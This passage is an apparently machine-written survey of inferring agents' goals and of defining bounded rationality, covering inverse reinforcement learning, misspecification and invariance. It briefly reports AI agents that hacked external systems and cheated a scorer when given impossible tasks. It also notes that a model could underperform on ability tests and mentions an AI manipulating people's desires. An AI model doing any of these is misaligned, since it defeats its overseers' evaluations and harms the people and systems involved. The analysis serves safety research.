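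The observer can measure the gap in value between A and B in dollars. If adding $5 to B makes the person choose each option half the time, the gap is worth $5 and the precision is 0.2 per dollar. But the observer still doesn't know how much the person values a dollar, and so can't tell a careful person who cares little from a careless one who cares a lot.

If precision is positive and the same for every decision, this ambiguity does little harm when advising one person. Doubling the assumed precision halves every inferred gap, which leaves the ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps unchanged. But precision may vary between decisions. Suppose the same person picks C over D 88.1% of the time, so that the product of precision and the gap is 2. If precision is constant, getting C instead of D matters twice as much as getting A instead of B, but if the second decision was easier and precision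 doubled, the two matter equally. A helper who can secure only one of these improvements needs to know whether precision changed.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who makes no assumption about how the agent plans. They model the agent as a reward function and a planner that turns reward functions into policies. Any reward function fits any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. More data can't help, since they assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

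One might hope to rule out such explanations by preferring simple ones. The table applies Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions to the chess player.

| Planner | Goal | What a helper would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looks a few moves ahead for the best result | Win | Point out winning moves |
| Makes the observed moves whatever the goal | None | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Make exactly the observed moves | Leave the play as it is |
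| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Avoid exactly the observed moves | Encourage different moves |
| Looks a few moves ahead for the worst result | Lose | Help the player lose |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program. The simplest explanation that fits the behaviour is a pair, a planner and a goal. Running the planner on the goal produces the policy, so a program for the policy needs only a few more bits than the pair. Each of the three middle explanations needs only a few more bits than the policy, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest explanation.

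A believable explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's goals would need a number for each such bias. The policy doesn't determine these numbers, since people disagree about which choices are irrational and sometimes change their minds.

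This last step is a conjecture. The final row of the table doesn't depend on it, because reversing both the planner and the goal always gives the same behaviour and adds only a few bits. Under a prior like Solomonoff's, however, even 20 extra bits make an explanation about a million times less likely. Simplicity could therefore favour the player who wants to win over the one who wants to lose, but the size and direction of the difference depend on the reference machine.

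Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the second explanation in the table, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the goal fails because each of the middle explanations has one trivial part. Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other contrived pairs would pass a test requiring the planner and goal to be about equally complex.

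Choosing the wrong explanation can lead to large losses. Whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. Manipulated behaviour is also ambiguous. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, they may have wanted it, or the advertisement may have caused a mistake. An AI system that gives the first explanation even a small probability may have a reason to push people towards desires that are easy to satisfy.

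Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that goals are unknowable. People judge one another's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few will be enough to infer goals.

How an agent reaches its decisions is also evidence of its goals. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites here, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, a researcher could use the code to tell whether it estimated its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The researcher would still have to establish that a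 variable labelled "cards" really represents the cards.

### Scoring how goal-directed a policy is

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy takes the opposite view, that behaviour alone can reveal a goal if it is sufficiently goal-directed. Kosoy proposes scoring any policy by finding a utility function and a prior that make the policy look like successful maximization. The score rises with how well the policy serves that utility function and falls with the number of bits needed to describe the utility function and the prior. A policy that takes 1,000 bits to describe can score at most about 1,000, and Kosoy interprets the score as roughly the number of those bits that contribute to the policy's agency.

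The penalty for complexity counts against the goal of making exactly the observed moves. Describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy, which cancels the credit for achieving it perfectly. "Win at chess" has a much shorter description. The hypothesis that the player wants to lose fails for another reason, because the score credits only goals that the behaviour serves well. This is itself a normative assumption about what having a goal means. Kosoy's proposal therefore supplies the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann ask for, rather than contradicting their theorem.

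Changing the reference machine changes the score by at most a constant, a guarantee that Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure lacks. But a stable score doesn't ensure a unique goal. Kosoy expects uniqueness only for highly goal-directed policies, since a rock, for example, has no natural utility function. Kosoy's first conjecture about uniqueness was false as stated even for an agent like AIXI, though other versions may be true.

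The proposal is weakest for agents with serious limits. Kosoy notes that the goal may be fully identifiable only in the limit where the agent already acts optimally and needs no help. For any other agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out what a helper gains by planning better. Kosoy suggests giving the helper an advantage such as faster hardware, but a stronger planner with a slightly wrong goal could also do more damage.

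### How much a wrong model matters

An observer may use a behavioural model knowing that it isn't quite right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors the standard models are robust to. The model of perfect optimality isn't robust to any. The noisy-choice model is more robust, because it leads to a reward function with the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes its best actions most often in every situation and takes every action at least occasionally.

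This condition allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones, which limited foresight tends to cause. A player who sees a winning combination 60% of the time satisfies it, but a player who can't look far enough ahead to find the combination, and so nearly always plays something else, does not. An observer who assumes noisy choice will wrongly conclude that the second player prefers the other move.

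Getting the whole ranking of policies right is harder. Under noisy choice, the observer gets it right only if their sole error is in the precision and the true precision is the same in every situation. If the precision doubles for easier decisions, as in the example with C and D, the observer still identifies the best action in each situation but can get trade-offs wrong.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure how large the errors can be. They use a distance between two reward functions that ranges from 0, when both functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when one ranks them in the reverse order of the other. The table shows the worst case for noisy choice.

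| What the observer gets wrong | Largest possible distance from the true reward |
| --- | --- |
| The precision, by any amount | 0 |
| The discount rate, by any amount | At least 0.5 |
| The probabilities of what each action leads to, by any amount | At least 0.5 |
| The observed policy, by any amount | Up to 1 |

The discount rate is how much a reward on the next step counts compared with the same reward now. Suppose the true rate is 0.990 but the observer assumes 0.991. The observer might infer a reward function that gives 991 for entering a certain room and −1,000 for leaving it on the next step. At the assumed rate, these rewards cancel out (991 − 0.991 × 1,000 = 0), so the person's behaviour can't be evidence against this reward function. At the true rate, each visit has a net value of 1 (991 − 0.990 × 1,000 = 1). An AI system that maximizes the inferred reward at the true rate may therefore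 go in and out of the room forever.

Errors about probabilities work the same way. If a person believes a lottery is equally likely to pay 1,000 or cost 1,000, it has no effect on their behaviour, so the observer can't rule out that their reward function includes it. If the true chance of winning is 51%, each play is worth 20 on average.

The last row of the table concerns small errors in the observed policy. Under the noisy-choice model, someone who picks A 50.1% of the time slightly prefers A, and someone who picks it 49.9% of the time slightly prefers B. Reliably telling 50.1% from an even split takes about a million observed choices. The distance does not account for how strong preferences are, and a mistake about a weak preference may be harmless. But the same frequencies could also come from a strong preference and very low precision.

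These are worst cases, since the observer doesn't have to infer a reward of 991 for a room, and ruling out such strange rewards would avoid the problem. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible reward functions could help, as long as the true one remains among them.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also begin with a negative result. When actions are continuous, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the observer's model and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But their proof changes the person's behaviour only in tiny regions around the actions the observer happens to see, and such a pattern is unlikely to arise by accident.

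They then prove a guarantee for better-behaved cases. Let θ be the unknown part of the reward function and *D* the average relative entropy between the person's actual choice probabilities and the model's. The expected squared error in the observer's estimate is at most

$$\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where *c* is larger when choices depend on θ in a more sharply peaked way. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. The main condition, roughly, is that an action that becomes less popular as θ rises never becomes popular again. This sounds natural, but Hong and colleagues describe a simple grid of nine cells that violates it. Going up from the centre is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

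The guarantee can also be too loose to use. In their grid-world experiments, the agent had five actions, the largest reward was 3 and the discount rate was 0.98. If a person acted on a rate of 0.97 instead, the formula would only show that *D* is at most 500. The unknown reward was between 1 and 4, so its squared error could be at most 9. The guarantee therefore gives no information unless *c* is above about 111.

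The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. When Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated a 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction, the error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than *D*. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The observer had to infer where the pad was, and its estimate improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the players' actual behaviour into its model.

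The two papers disagree less than they seem to. The observer in Hong and colleagues' experiments had to infer only one number, such as the position of the pad, so it couldn't wrongly infer a room with a reward of 991. Mixing the players' own behaviour into a model is also an unusually direct way to improve it. The experiments show that inference can be stable when the observer already knows most of the goal. That much prior knowledge is plausible for a spacecraft's goal but much less so for a person's values.

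Assuming that a person's choices are noisy can still cause large errors in inferring their goals in simple tasks. In simulations in Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly making this assumption harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead moves toward a small reward nearby because a larger one is more than four steps away. An observer who assumes noisy choice concludes that the person values the two rewards about equally.

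### Inferring the budget as well as the goal

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer how much computation an agent uses along with its goal. Their example is an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one but heads for the blue star when the orange one is harder to find. No reward function makes all of its routes optimal, but a limit on how far it can look ahead explains them. Noisy choice fails here because it makes mistakes depend only on the value of each option, not on how hard the best one is to find.

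The method works with any search procedure that can stop at any time and still give an answer. The observer runs the search once, up to the largest budget under consideration, and records the answer at each step. This shows what an agent with each smaller budget would do, with almost no extra computation. The observer then finds the goal and the distribution of budgets that make the agent's observed actions most likely.

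The table shows how often this method predicted the right answer in three tasks. The rival method is noisy choice in the first two tasks. In the third, chess, it is a fixed-budget search that varies how much the player relies on habit.

| Task | Rival model | Inferred budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next move in a maze | 20% | 44% |
| Colour a speaker is describing, players grouped by skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
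| Colour a speaker is describing, rounds grouped by difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Next move in chess, players grouped by rating | 43.77% | 44.17% |

The large gain in the maze is weak evidence about people, because Jacob and colleagues generated the routes with their own model of a limited agent. Even on these routes, the method recovered the budgets almost perfectly but predicted fewer than half of the moves. They attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards, so the method inferred the agents' limits more accurately than their goals.

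The chess results are better evidence that the budgets measure something real. Inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move. But Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win, and let only the budget vary between groups. A player who had lost interest in winning would look like one who wasn't thinking far ahead, so the study doesn't settle whether players miss wins because of limited planning or a lack of interest.

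Research in 2025 and 2026 inferred people's limits in more detail. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) introduces a method in which how far a person looks ahead can vary with the situation. The method imitated people more accurately, and the inferred depth of foresight was associated with individual traits. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to recover a person's rewards and an information cost by modelling the person as first choosing what to pay attention to. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a robot learns from a few demonstrations by inferring a short program that represents the demonstrator's intent, including subgoals and the order of steps. The method assumes limits on planning both the task and the movements.

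A more flexible model of limits also gives the observer more ways to explain the same behaviour. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) addresses this by observing people in situations chosen so that different limits lead to different behaviour. The same idea could help with the chess player. Suppose the player finds the winning move 20% of the time with one minute to think and 80% with ten. A limit on foresight easily explains the change. If the player still ignores the move after someone points it out, a lack of interest is more likely.

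Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because a player might want to win only in slow games. The test requires the normative assumption that extra time changes the player's limits but not their goals. This assumption is much weaker than a complete model of how the player thinks, and it is usually reasonable. Evaluators can run the same test on an AI system by changing its token budget.

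An evaluator may not need to identify a single goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world and derive limits on how it could behave in environments where nobody has observed it. If every explanation that fits the evidence predicts safe behaviour in a new environment, the evaluator doesn't have to choose between them. If some predict harm, past behaviour isn't enough to establish safety.

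### Whether there is an agent at all

All of these methods assume there is an agent whose goals can be inferred. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether something is an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of choices that the observer makes. They start from a standard definition of agency with four conditions and argue that each condition requires such a choice.

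| Condition for agency | What the observer chooses | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is separate from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary | A person's stick could be part of the person or of the environment |
| It is the source of its actions | Which variables to include in a causal model | A falling wall seems to act only if one leaves out the wrecking ball |
| It has a goal | Which goals count as meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20°C could have the goal of setting 20°C |
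| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule never changes |

The third condition is closest to the problem of inferring goals. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, so an observer always needs a further principle to decide which goals to attribute to the agent.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof for later work. Their examples show that some systems can be agents in one plausible frame but not in another. They don't show that this is true of every system, or how often it happens. Speed in physics also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting it from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues don't yet have such rules, so an observer who learns that something is an agent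 in one frame can't work out whether it is an agent in another.

Kosoy's score partly addresses the third condition. It still depends on the choice of machine, but switching between two machines changes it by at most a constant, so a policy whose score is large compared with that constant counts as goal-directed on both. However, the agent's boundary must already be given, because computing the score requires specifying which events are the agent's actions and which are its observations.

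Another reply is to choose between frames by their predictive power, which Abel and colleagues suggest as a possible principle. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly argued that one should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful. An observer who assumes that a working thermostat wants 20°C can predict that it will turn on the heating when someone opens a window in winter. With the broken thermostat, the same assumption lets the observer predict only that its setting will never change. An observer can also count a chess program's library of opening moves as part of the program or as part of its environment. In either frame, assuming that the program is trying to win helps the observer predict its moves in positions that nobody has seen before.

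## Which invariances to demand of a definition

The prediction that a chess program will try to win holds wherever the observer draws the program's boundary. But a definition of bounded rationality that didn't depend on any modelling choices would have to count every agent as rational.

### Why no definition can survive every change

If the verdict "rational" must stay the same whenever the utility function changes, a definition has to call every behaviour rational. For example, some utility function rewards a chess player exactly for always resigning on the first move, and as Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, this behaviour is then optimal whatever the player's prior. Since the player is rational under that utility function, the player must also be rational when the aim is to win. The same argument works for any other behaviour.

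The same argument applies to machines. For any program, we can describe a machine that runs only that program, which is then bounded-optimal on that machine because there are no alternatives. If bounded optimality could not depend on the machine, every program would be bounded-optimal on every machine.

If the permitted changes can turn any pair of agent and problem into any other, a definition whose verdict never changes must give every pair the same verdict, so it admits every agent or none. Pareto optimality fails in this way, because Leike and Hutter showed that every policy satisfies it. A sensible demand for invariance must therefore specify which changes it covers.

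A natural rule is that a definition's verdict may change with the agent's situation but not with the notation. This rule is hard to apply because some changes that are only notational for an ideal agent alter the situation of a limited one.

### Units of utility

Utility has no natural unit, so whether an agent counts as boundedly rational should not depend on the unit the theorist chooses. If thinking reduces utility, the size of that reduction must be converted whenever the unit changes. Liu notes that the economist Roy Radner also counted observation, memory, communication and delay as costs, and these would need converting as well.

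Doubling the utilities but not the penalty per step of thinking is a different change, because it doubles the stakes. With a penalty of 1.2 per step, the agent in the earlier four-step example should think for two steps when a correct decision is worth 10 points and for three when it is worth 20.

A measure of goals can confuse the two changes. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score an agent by how much better its behaviour is predicted by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. Their example is a mouse that always moves towards a piece of cheese, where reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. If the observer uses the noisy-choice formula with a fixed precision of 1, the average log probability of the mouse's moves is −0.13. Doubling the utilities raises this to −0.018, so the mouse seems more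 goal-directed even though its goal is the same.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid dependence on the units of utility by using whichever precision predicts behaviour best. Doubling the utilities halves the best precision and leaves the prediction unchanged. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 in any units, and one that always does so scores 0.69.

Their measure is also unchanged when the utilities are multiplied by a negative number, which is more invariance than most evaluators would want. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too. With this measure, an evaluator could learn that an AI system's actions closely track people's welfare without learning whether the system promotes or harms it. MacDermott and colleagues mention the simple remedy of making the score negative when the agent does worse than chance.

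### Machines and encodings

The best argument for ignoring the machine a program runs on is that a theory of rationality shouldn't go out of date with each new processor. Russell and Subramanian describe such a standard, called calculative rationality, which a program meets if it eventually returns the action that would have been best when it started computing. Because the standard doesn't depend on the computer's speed, it also counts a chess program as rational if it takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to choose a move.

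A weaker demand is easier to meet if computation has a price. Suppose a machine becomes *k* times slower, and the program that used to be best takes *n* steps at a price of *p* each. Its score falls by

$$(k-1)\,n\,p$$

Slowing the machine down can't raise the best achievable score, so the program that was best before is still within this amount of the new best. In the four-step example, with a time penalty of 0.9 per step at the original speed, the best program takes three steps. At half speed it scores 3.1 and the new best program scores 4.2, so the gap is 1.1, which is within the limit of 2.7.

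Under a hard deadline, a program that finishes slightly late may lose everything, so a small change in machine speed can greatly change how well it performs. Universal asymptotic bounded optimality handles deadlines by allowing the program a machine *k* times faster. Polynomial-time definitions also allow for different kinds of computer, but they ignore much larger differences in running time.

The same reasoning applies to encodings. If an agent can translate a new description of a problem into the old one in *t* steps, it can then carry on as before, so its best score falls by at most the penalty for *t* steps. A reasonable test is therefore to treat two encodings as interchangeable only if the agent can translate between them, in either direction, in few steps. Two notations for chess moves pass this test, but a large number and the list of its prime factors don't, because factoring appears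 to be much harder than multiplying. The number and the list are equivalent for an ideal agent, but a limited agent faces a different problem depending on which it is given.

By this test, splitting an option in two should make no difference, but it changes MacDermott and colleagues' score. Suppose the theorist lists "go left" twice. When the cheese is on the left, the best prediction must divide its probability between two entries, but a prediction of random choice among three entries is even less accurate. The score of a mouse that always finds the cheese rises from 0.69 to 0.75, though its behaviour is unchanged. Rational inattention with Shannon's cost passes this test.

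### The language of the prior

Two agents with the same evidence shouldn't reach different conclusions just because they describe hypotheses in different programming languages. No prior based on program length can meet this demand exactly, so theorists usually accept a constant difference in program length. But the dogmatic version of AIXI shows that a difference of a few bits can ruin an agent's actions.

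A constant can also have a larger effect than its size suggests when the conclusion is about computation. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines the depth of a task as the least work a system needs when it receives only a short input. The input can be at most as long as the shortest program that produces a solution on a fixed reference machine, plus a chosen margin. Replacing the reference machine changes this limit by at most a constant number of bits.

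In one of Sunehag's examples, a system searches for a hidden string of *n* bits, and the input can reveal the first few. Each revealed bit halves the search, so if a new reference machine changes the allowance by 10 bits, the work can change by a factor of about 1,000. The change is constant in bits but not in steps, so a theorist who claims "at most a constant" should state the constant in the units that matter for the conclusion.

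### Where the agent ends

Most definitions assume a clear boundary between the agent and the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this assumption with Alexei, a player who sees a video game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. A robot named Emmy has no such fixed channels because she is part of the world she is trying to change. She is also too small to hold a complete model of her surroundings.

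Even ordinary software has no single natural boundary between agent and environment. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a game-playing program that shrinks the screen image before processing it. One can treat the shrinking as part of the program or part of the game. The average reward of a fixed policy is the same either way, but the optimal policy and the best achievable reward can differ.

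Jiang gives an example with only one action, which earns 1 in one situation and 0 in another. The two situations are equally common, so the average is 0.5. The learning program treats them as identical. If the boundary hides the difference from the agent, a standard theorem guarantees an average of 0.5. If the difference counts as visible, the theorem guarantees only −0.5 for the same program. Jiang restates the assumptions in terms of averages over data that the program could collect, which gives a guarantee of 0.5 in both cases. But Jiang doesn't insist that every analysis be independent of the boundary, because the usual assumptions make the mathematics easier.

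Bounded optimality can be invariant to this kind of change. Suppose a program earns 1 for pressing the left button at a red light and the right button at a green one, but a fixed camera shows both lights in the same grey. The program earns half as much as an ideal agent that sees colour, but no program that receives the camera's picture could do better. Bounded optimality always compares the program with others that receive the same picture, so it doesn't matter whether the theorist assigns the camera to the machine or to the world, as long as nobody can change the camera.

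Copies of the agent are harder to deal with. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical code and experiences. With the payoffs used earlier, if changing the program changes both agents, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. If it changes only one, that agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. The best program therefore depends on whether the copy counts as part of the agent.

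In Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, the agent can avoid the question in this case because it judges a rival's advice by the rewards it gets when it tests that advice. If the copies always act alike, cooperating always yields a reward of 3 and defecting always yields 1, so the agent learns to cooperate without deciding what counts as part of itself.

AIXI fails more completely, because, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, the environments it considers do not include a world containing a second AIXI. Kosoy adds an objection called "Cartesian privilege", which is that AIXI measures a hypothesis's simplicity by how easily it describes the agent's own observations. Physicists look for simple equations about particles and fields, and these would become far more complicated if rewritten to describe the colours on someone's retina. Kosoy has proposed a theory without this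 privileged viewpoint, but it imposes what Kosoy calls a "bizarre constraint" on an agent's values.

The boundary also matters when evaluators describe what an AI system knows. Sunehag contrasts a language model on its own with a model inside a program that writes prompts, checks answers and tries again. A helpful prompt is outside information for the model alone, but the larger system produces it itself. Testing either one is legitimate, so it's reasonable to ask evaluators to state where they draw the boundary, but not to expect the same result for both.

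### Stability as computing power changes

Nobody expects an agent to act the same way with a second to think as with an hour. Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a 1987 paper that appeared online in 2013, therefore asks how an agent's performance ought to change with its resources. Horvitz wants three things:

- The value of a computation should rise with the resources available, at least over useful ranges.
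- It should change continuously. If jumps are unavoidable, a given change in resources should cause a jump of at most a stated size.
- The agent should choose whichever of its methods is most valuable for the resources it has, which Horvitz calls bounded optimality.

Horvitz infers that decisions will become as good as the ideal once the agent has enough resources for a complete analysis. This holds as long as one of the agent's methods can carry out that analysis.

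These demands allow the choice of method to change suddenly. Horvitz describes a system that must decide how to treat a patient with breathing trouble. Random simulation eventually gives a precise probability for the suspected condition, while a simplified model gives a rough one sooner. Simulation is better if the patient can wait, but a sudden shortage of oxygen makes the simplified model the better choice.

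In the four-step example, the best number of steps drops from three to two when the penalty per step reaches 1.0. Both choices score 5.5 at that penalty, so the agent's score doesn't jump when its choice changes. The score never jumps with a penalty per step and a finite list of programs, because each program's score falls linearly as the penalty rises, and the agent's score is the highest of these at each penalty. Under a hard limit the score can jump, as it does from 6.0 to 7.5 when the limit rises from one step to two, so we can require only that the jumps be bounded.

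More resources help an agent only if it is free to leave some unused. For example, a patient is worse off if a medical system keeps calculating past the best moment to act. But even an agent that can stop early may do worse with more resources.

Demski and Garrabrant show this with an agent that can take $5 or $10. It looks for a proof that taking $5 pays more than taking $10, takes $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes $10. It takes $10 after a short search but $5 after a long enough one, because it then finds a proof of the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0". If a proof of this statement were within reach, the agent would find it and take $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true.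 By Löb's theorem, any statement whose truth provably follows from its own provability can be proved, so the proof exists.

Bounded optimality rules this agent out, because a designer comparing programs from outside can see that a program that takes the $10 earns more. Games are an exception that is harder to remove. In the 100-round prisoner's dilemma, players with at most 99 states can cooperate throughout, while unlimited players defect. Each player's limit is useful because the other player can rely on it. Horvitz's first demand is therefore reasonable for a single agent, but not when others respond to its limits.

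The demand for convergence excludes some simple decision rules. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8 and values spread evenly between 0 and 1 gets 0.9 on average, even when there is no penalty for looking at more options. An agent whose objective includes a penalty for using information does converge, and *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) describes the perfect optimizer as the extreme case of such an agent. Failing to converge is a serious fault in a general definition of rational choice, though not in a rule meant for one environment.

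### Whether the machine belongs in the definition

Russell and Subramanian hold that a definition can guide the design of actual agents only if it takes account of the machine. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* applies a similar view to AI agents, suggesting that an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given what it knows and can do. On this view, a definition should not set a standard that no machine can meet.

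The opposing view is that we learn little about an agent from a verdict that rests on an arbitrary limit. For example, an agent might count as rational with a budget of 1,000 steps and irrational with 1,001, when nobody can say why the budget should be 1,000. This objection is strong when a theorist chooses the limit for convenience, but weak when an engineer has measured it.

Sunehag's compromise is to compare systems at every budget. One system has a better "grasp" of a task than another if it can reach every level of performance the other can reach, with no more work. This comparison doesn't depend on a chosen budget, but it often gives no ranking. For example, it can't rank Horvitz's two medical methods, because one is better early on and the other later. An evaluator who needs a ranking then has to say which budget matters.

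Sometimes a ranking holds even when the size of the advantage changes. Sunehag compares two models whose independent attempts at a task succeed 10% and 40% of the time. For a 90% chance of at least one success, the first needs 22 attempts and the second needs 5. For a 50% chance, they need 7 and 2. The second model never needs more attempts than the first, whatever reliability the evaluator requires.

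Much of the disagreement disappears once one asks what a conclusion will be used for. An agent deciding which action to take or how long to think has a particular machine, so the answers should depend on that machine. People ask what an agent wants, or whether it is safe, partly to predict what it will do on a different machine or with a larger budget. An answer that holds only at the tested budget is much less useful for such predictions.

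### Goals and safety as computing power grows

One attempt to separate goals from ability is by Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They measure how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given:

$$\frac{\text{actual score}-\text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of its abilities}-\text{random score}}$$

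In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Suppose random choice gives 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model averages 16 cm. The measure is then 0.5. A more capable model that could reach 18 cm but averages 16.5 cm also gets 0.5, although its towers are taller.

Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities from smaller tasks, such as judging the height of a single block. Most of the eight models they tested fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements when building a tower. Encouraging them to try harder helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method also has a weakness that matters for safety, because a model that holds back on the smaller tasks too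 will look less able and more goal-directed than it is.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument leads to a more basic objection to the proposal that verdicts about goals shouldn't depend on computing power. An observer who sees only behaviour can't infer a goal without assuming something about the agent's limits, so the verdict seems bound to depend on them. But some conclusions hold for every plausible limit. Suppose the four-step agent stops after two steps. If each step deducts 0.9 points, the decision could be worth anywhere from 6 to 9 points to the agent, and if each step deducts 1.2, from 8 to 12. An observer who knows only that the deduction is between these values can still conclude that the decision is worth between 6 and 12 points. If the agent then takes three steps over another decision with the same chances of success, that decision must matter at least as much to it as the first,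 whatever the deduction, provided it is the same for both.

More thought can also change what an agent wants. Demski and Garrabrant mention agents that discover their goal was defined in terms of a mistaken picture of the world. A definition shouldn't hide such a change, so we should demand the same verdict under a larger budget only when the goal has stayed the same. This is hard to test from outside, because an observer may not know whether the agent has revised its goal or only become better at pursuing it.

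Safety guarantees differ in how far they depend on computing power. A quantilizer's guarantee holds however well or badly it has ranked the actions, so extra computation can't invalidate it. But finding that a model can't solve a dangerous problem with 1 million tokens doesn't guarantee that it can't solve it with 10 million.

A larger budget can also change how a system behaves when it fails. Sunehag discusses a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat the scorer had usually been given an impossible task by accident. An agent that gives up early fails such a task, while one that keeps trying can succeed only by cheating.

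Rejecting every safety guarantee that depends on a limit would be too strict. Encryption protects data only against attackers with limited computing power, and it is still worth using. A guarantee that depends on a limit should state the largest budget it covers, and that budget should exceed what the system or an attacker could plausibly obtain. The verdict should stay the same for every budget up to that maximum.

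### How the approaches compare

In the table, "exact" means an approach meets a demand exactly, "slack" means it does so up to a stated slack, and "no" means it doesn't meet the demand. A dash means the demand doesn't arise. Rescaling also applies to any price or aspiration level. The boundary column allows for copies of the agent. For theories of choice, the last column covers Horvitz's demands, including convergence to the ideal. For measures of goals, it shows whether the verdict stays the same as the agent becomes more capable. For the class of rivals, the slack is the delay before the guarantee begins to hold, which can be extremely long.

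Rational inattention meets more of these demands exactly than any other approach, largely because it assumes unlimited computation. Meeting the most demands therefore doesn't make it the best theory of agents limited mainly by computation.

| Approach | Rescaled utility | Different machine | New encoding | Prior's language | Agent's boundary | More computing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
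| Satisficing with a fixed level and no deadline | Exact | Exact | No | – | No | No |
| Bounded optimality with a deadline | Exact | No (slack for the universal version) | No | – | No | Slack |
| Resource-rational analysis with a price per step | Exact | Slack | Slack | – | No | Exact |
| Polynomial-time choice | Exact | Slack | Slack | – | No | – |
| Rational inattention with Shannon's cost | Exact | Exact | Exact | – | No | Exact |
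| AIXI | Exact | – | No | No | No | – |
| Oesterheld and colleagues' class of rivals | Exact | Slack | Slack | Slack | Slack | Slack |
| Games between finite automata | Exact | No | No | – | No | No |
| MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goals | Exact | – | No | – | No | No |
| Everitt and colleagues' measure of goals | Exact | – | No | – | No | Exact, if the ability tests are accurate |
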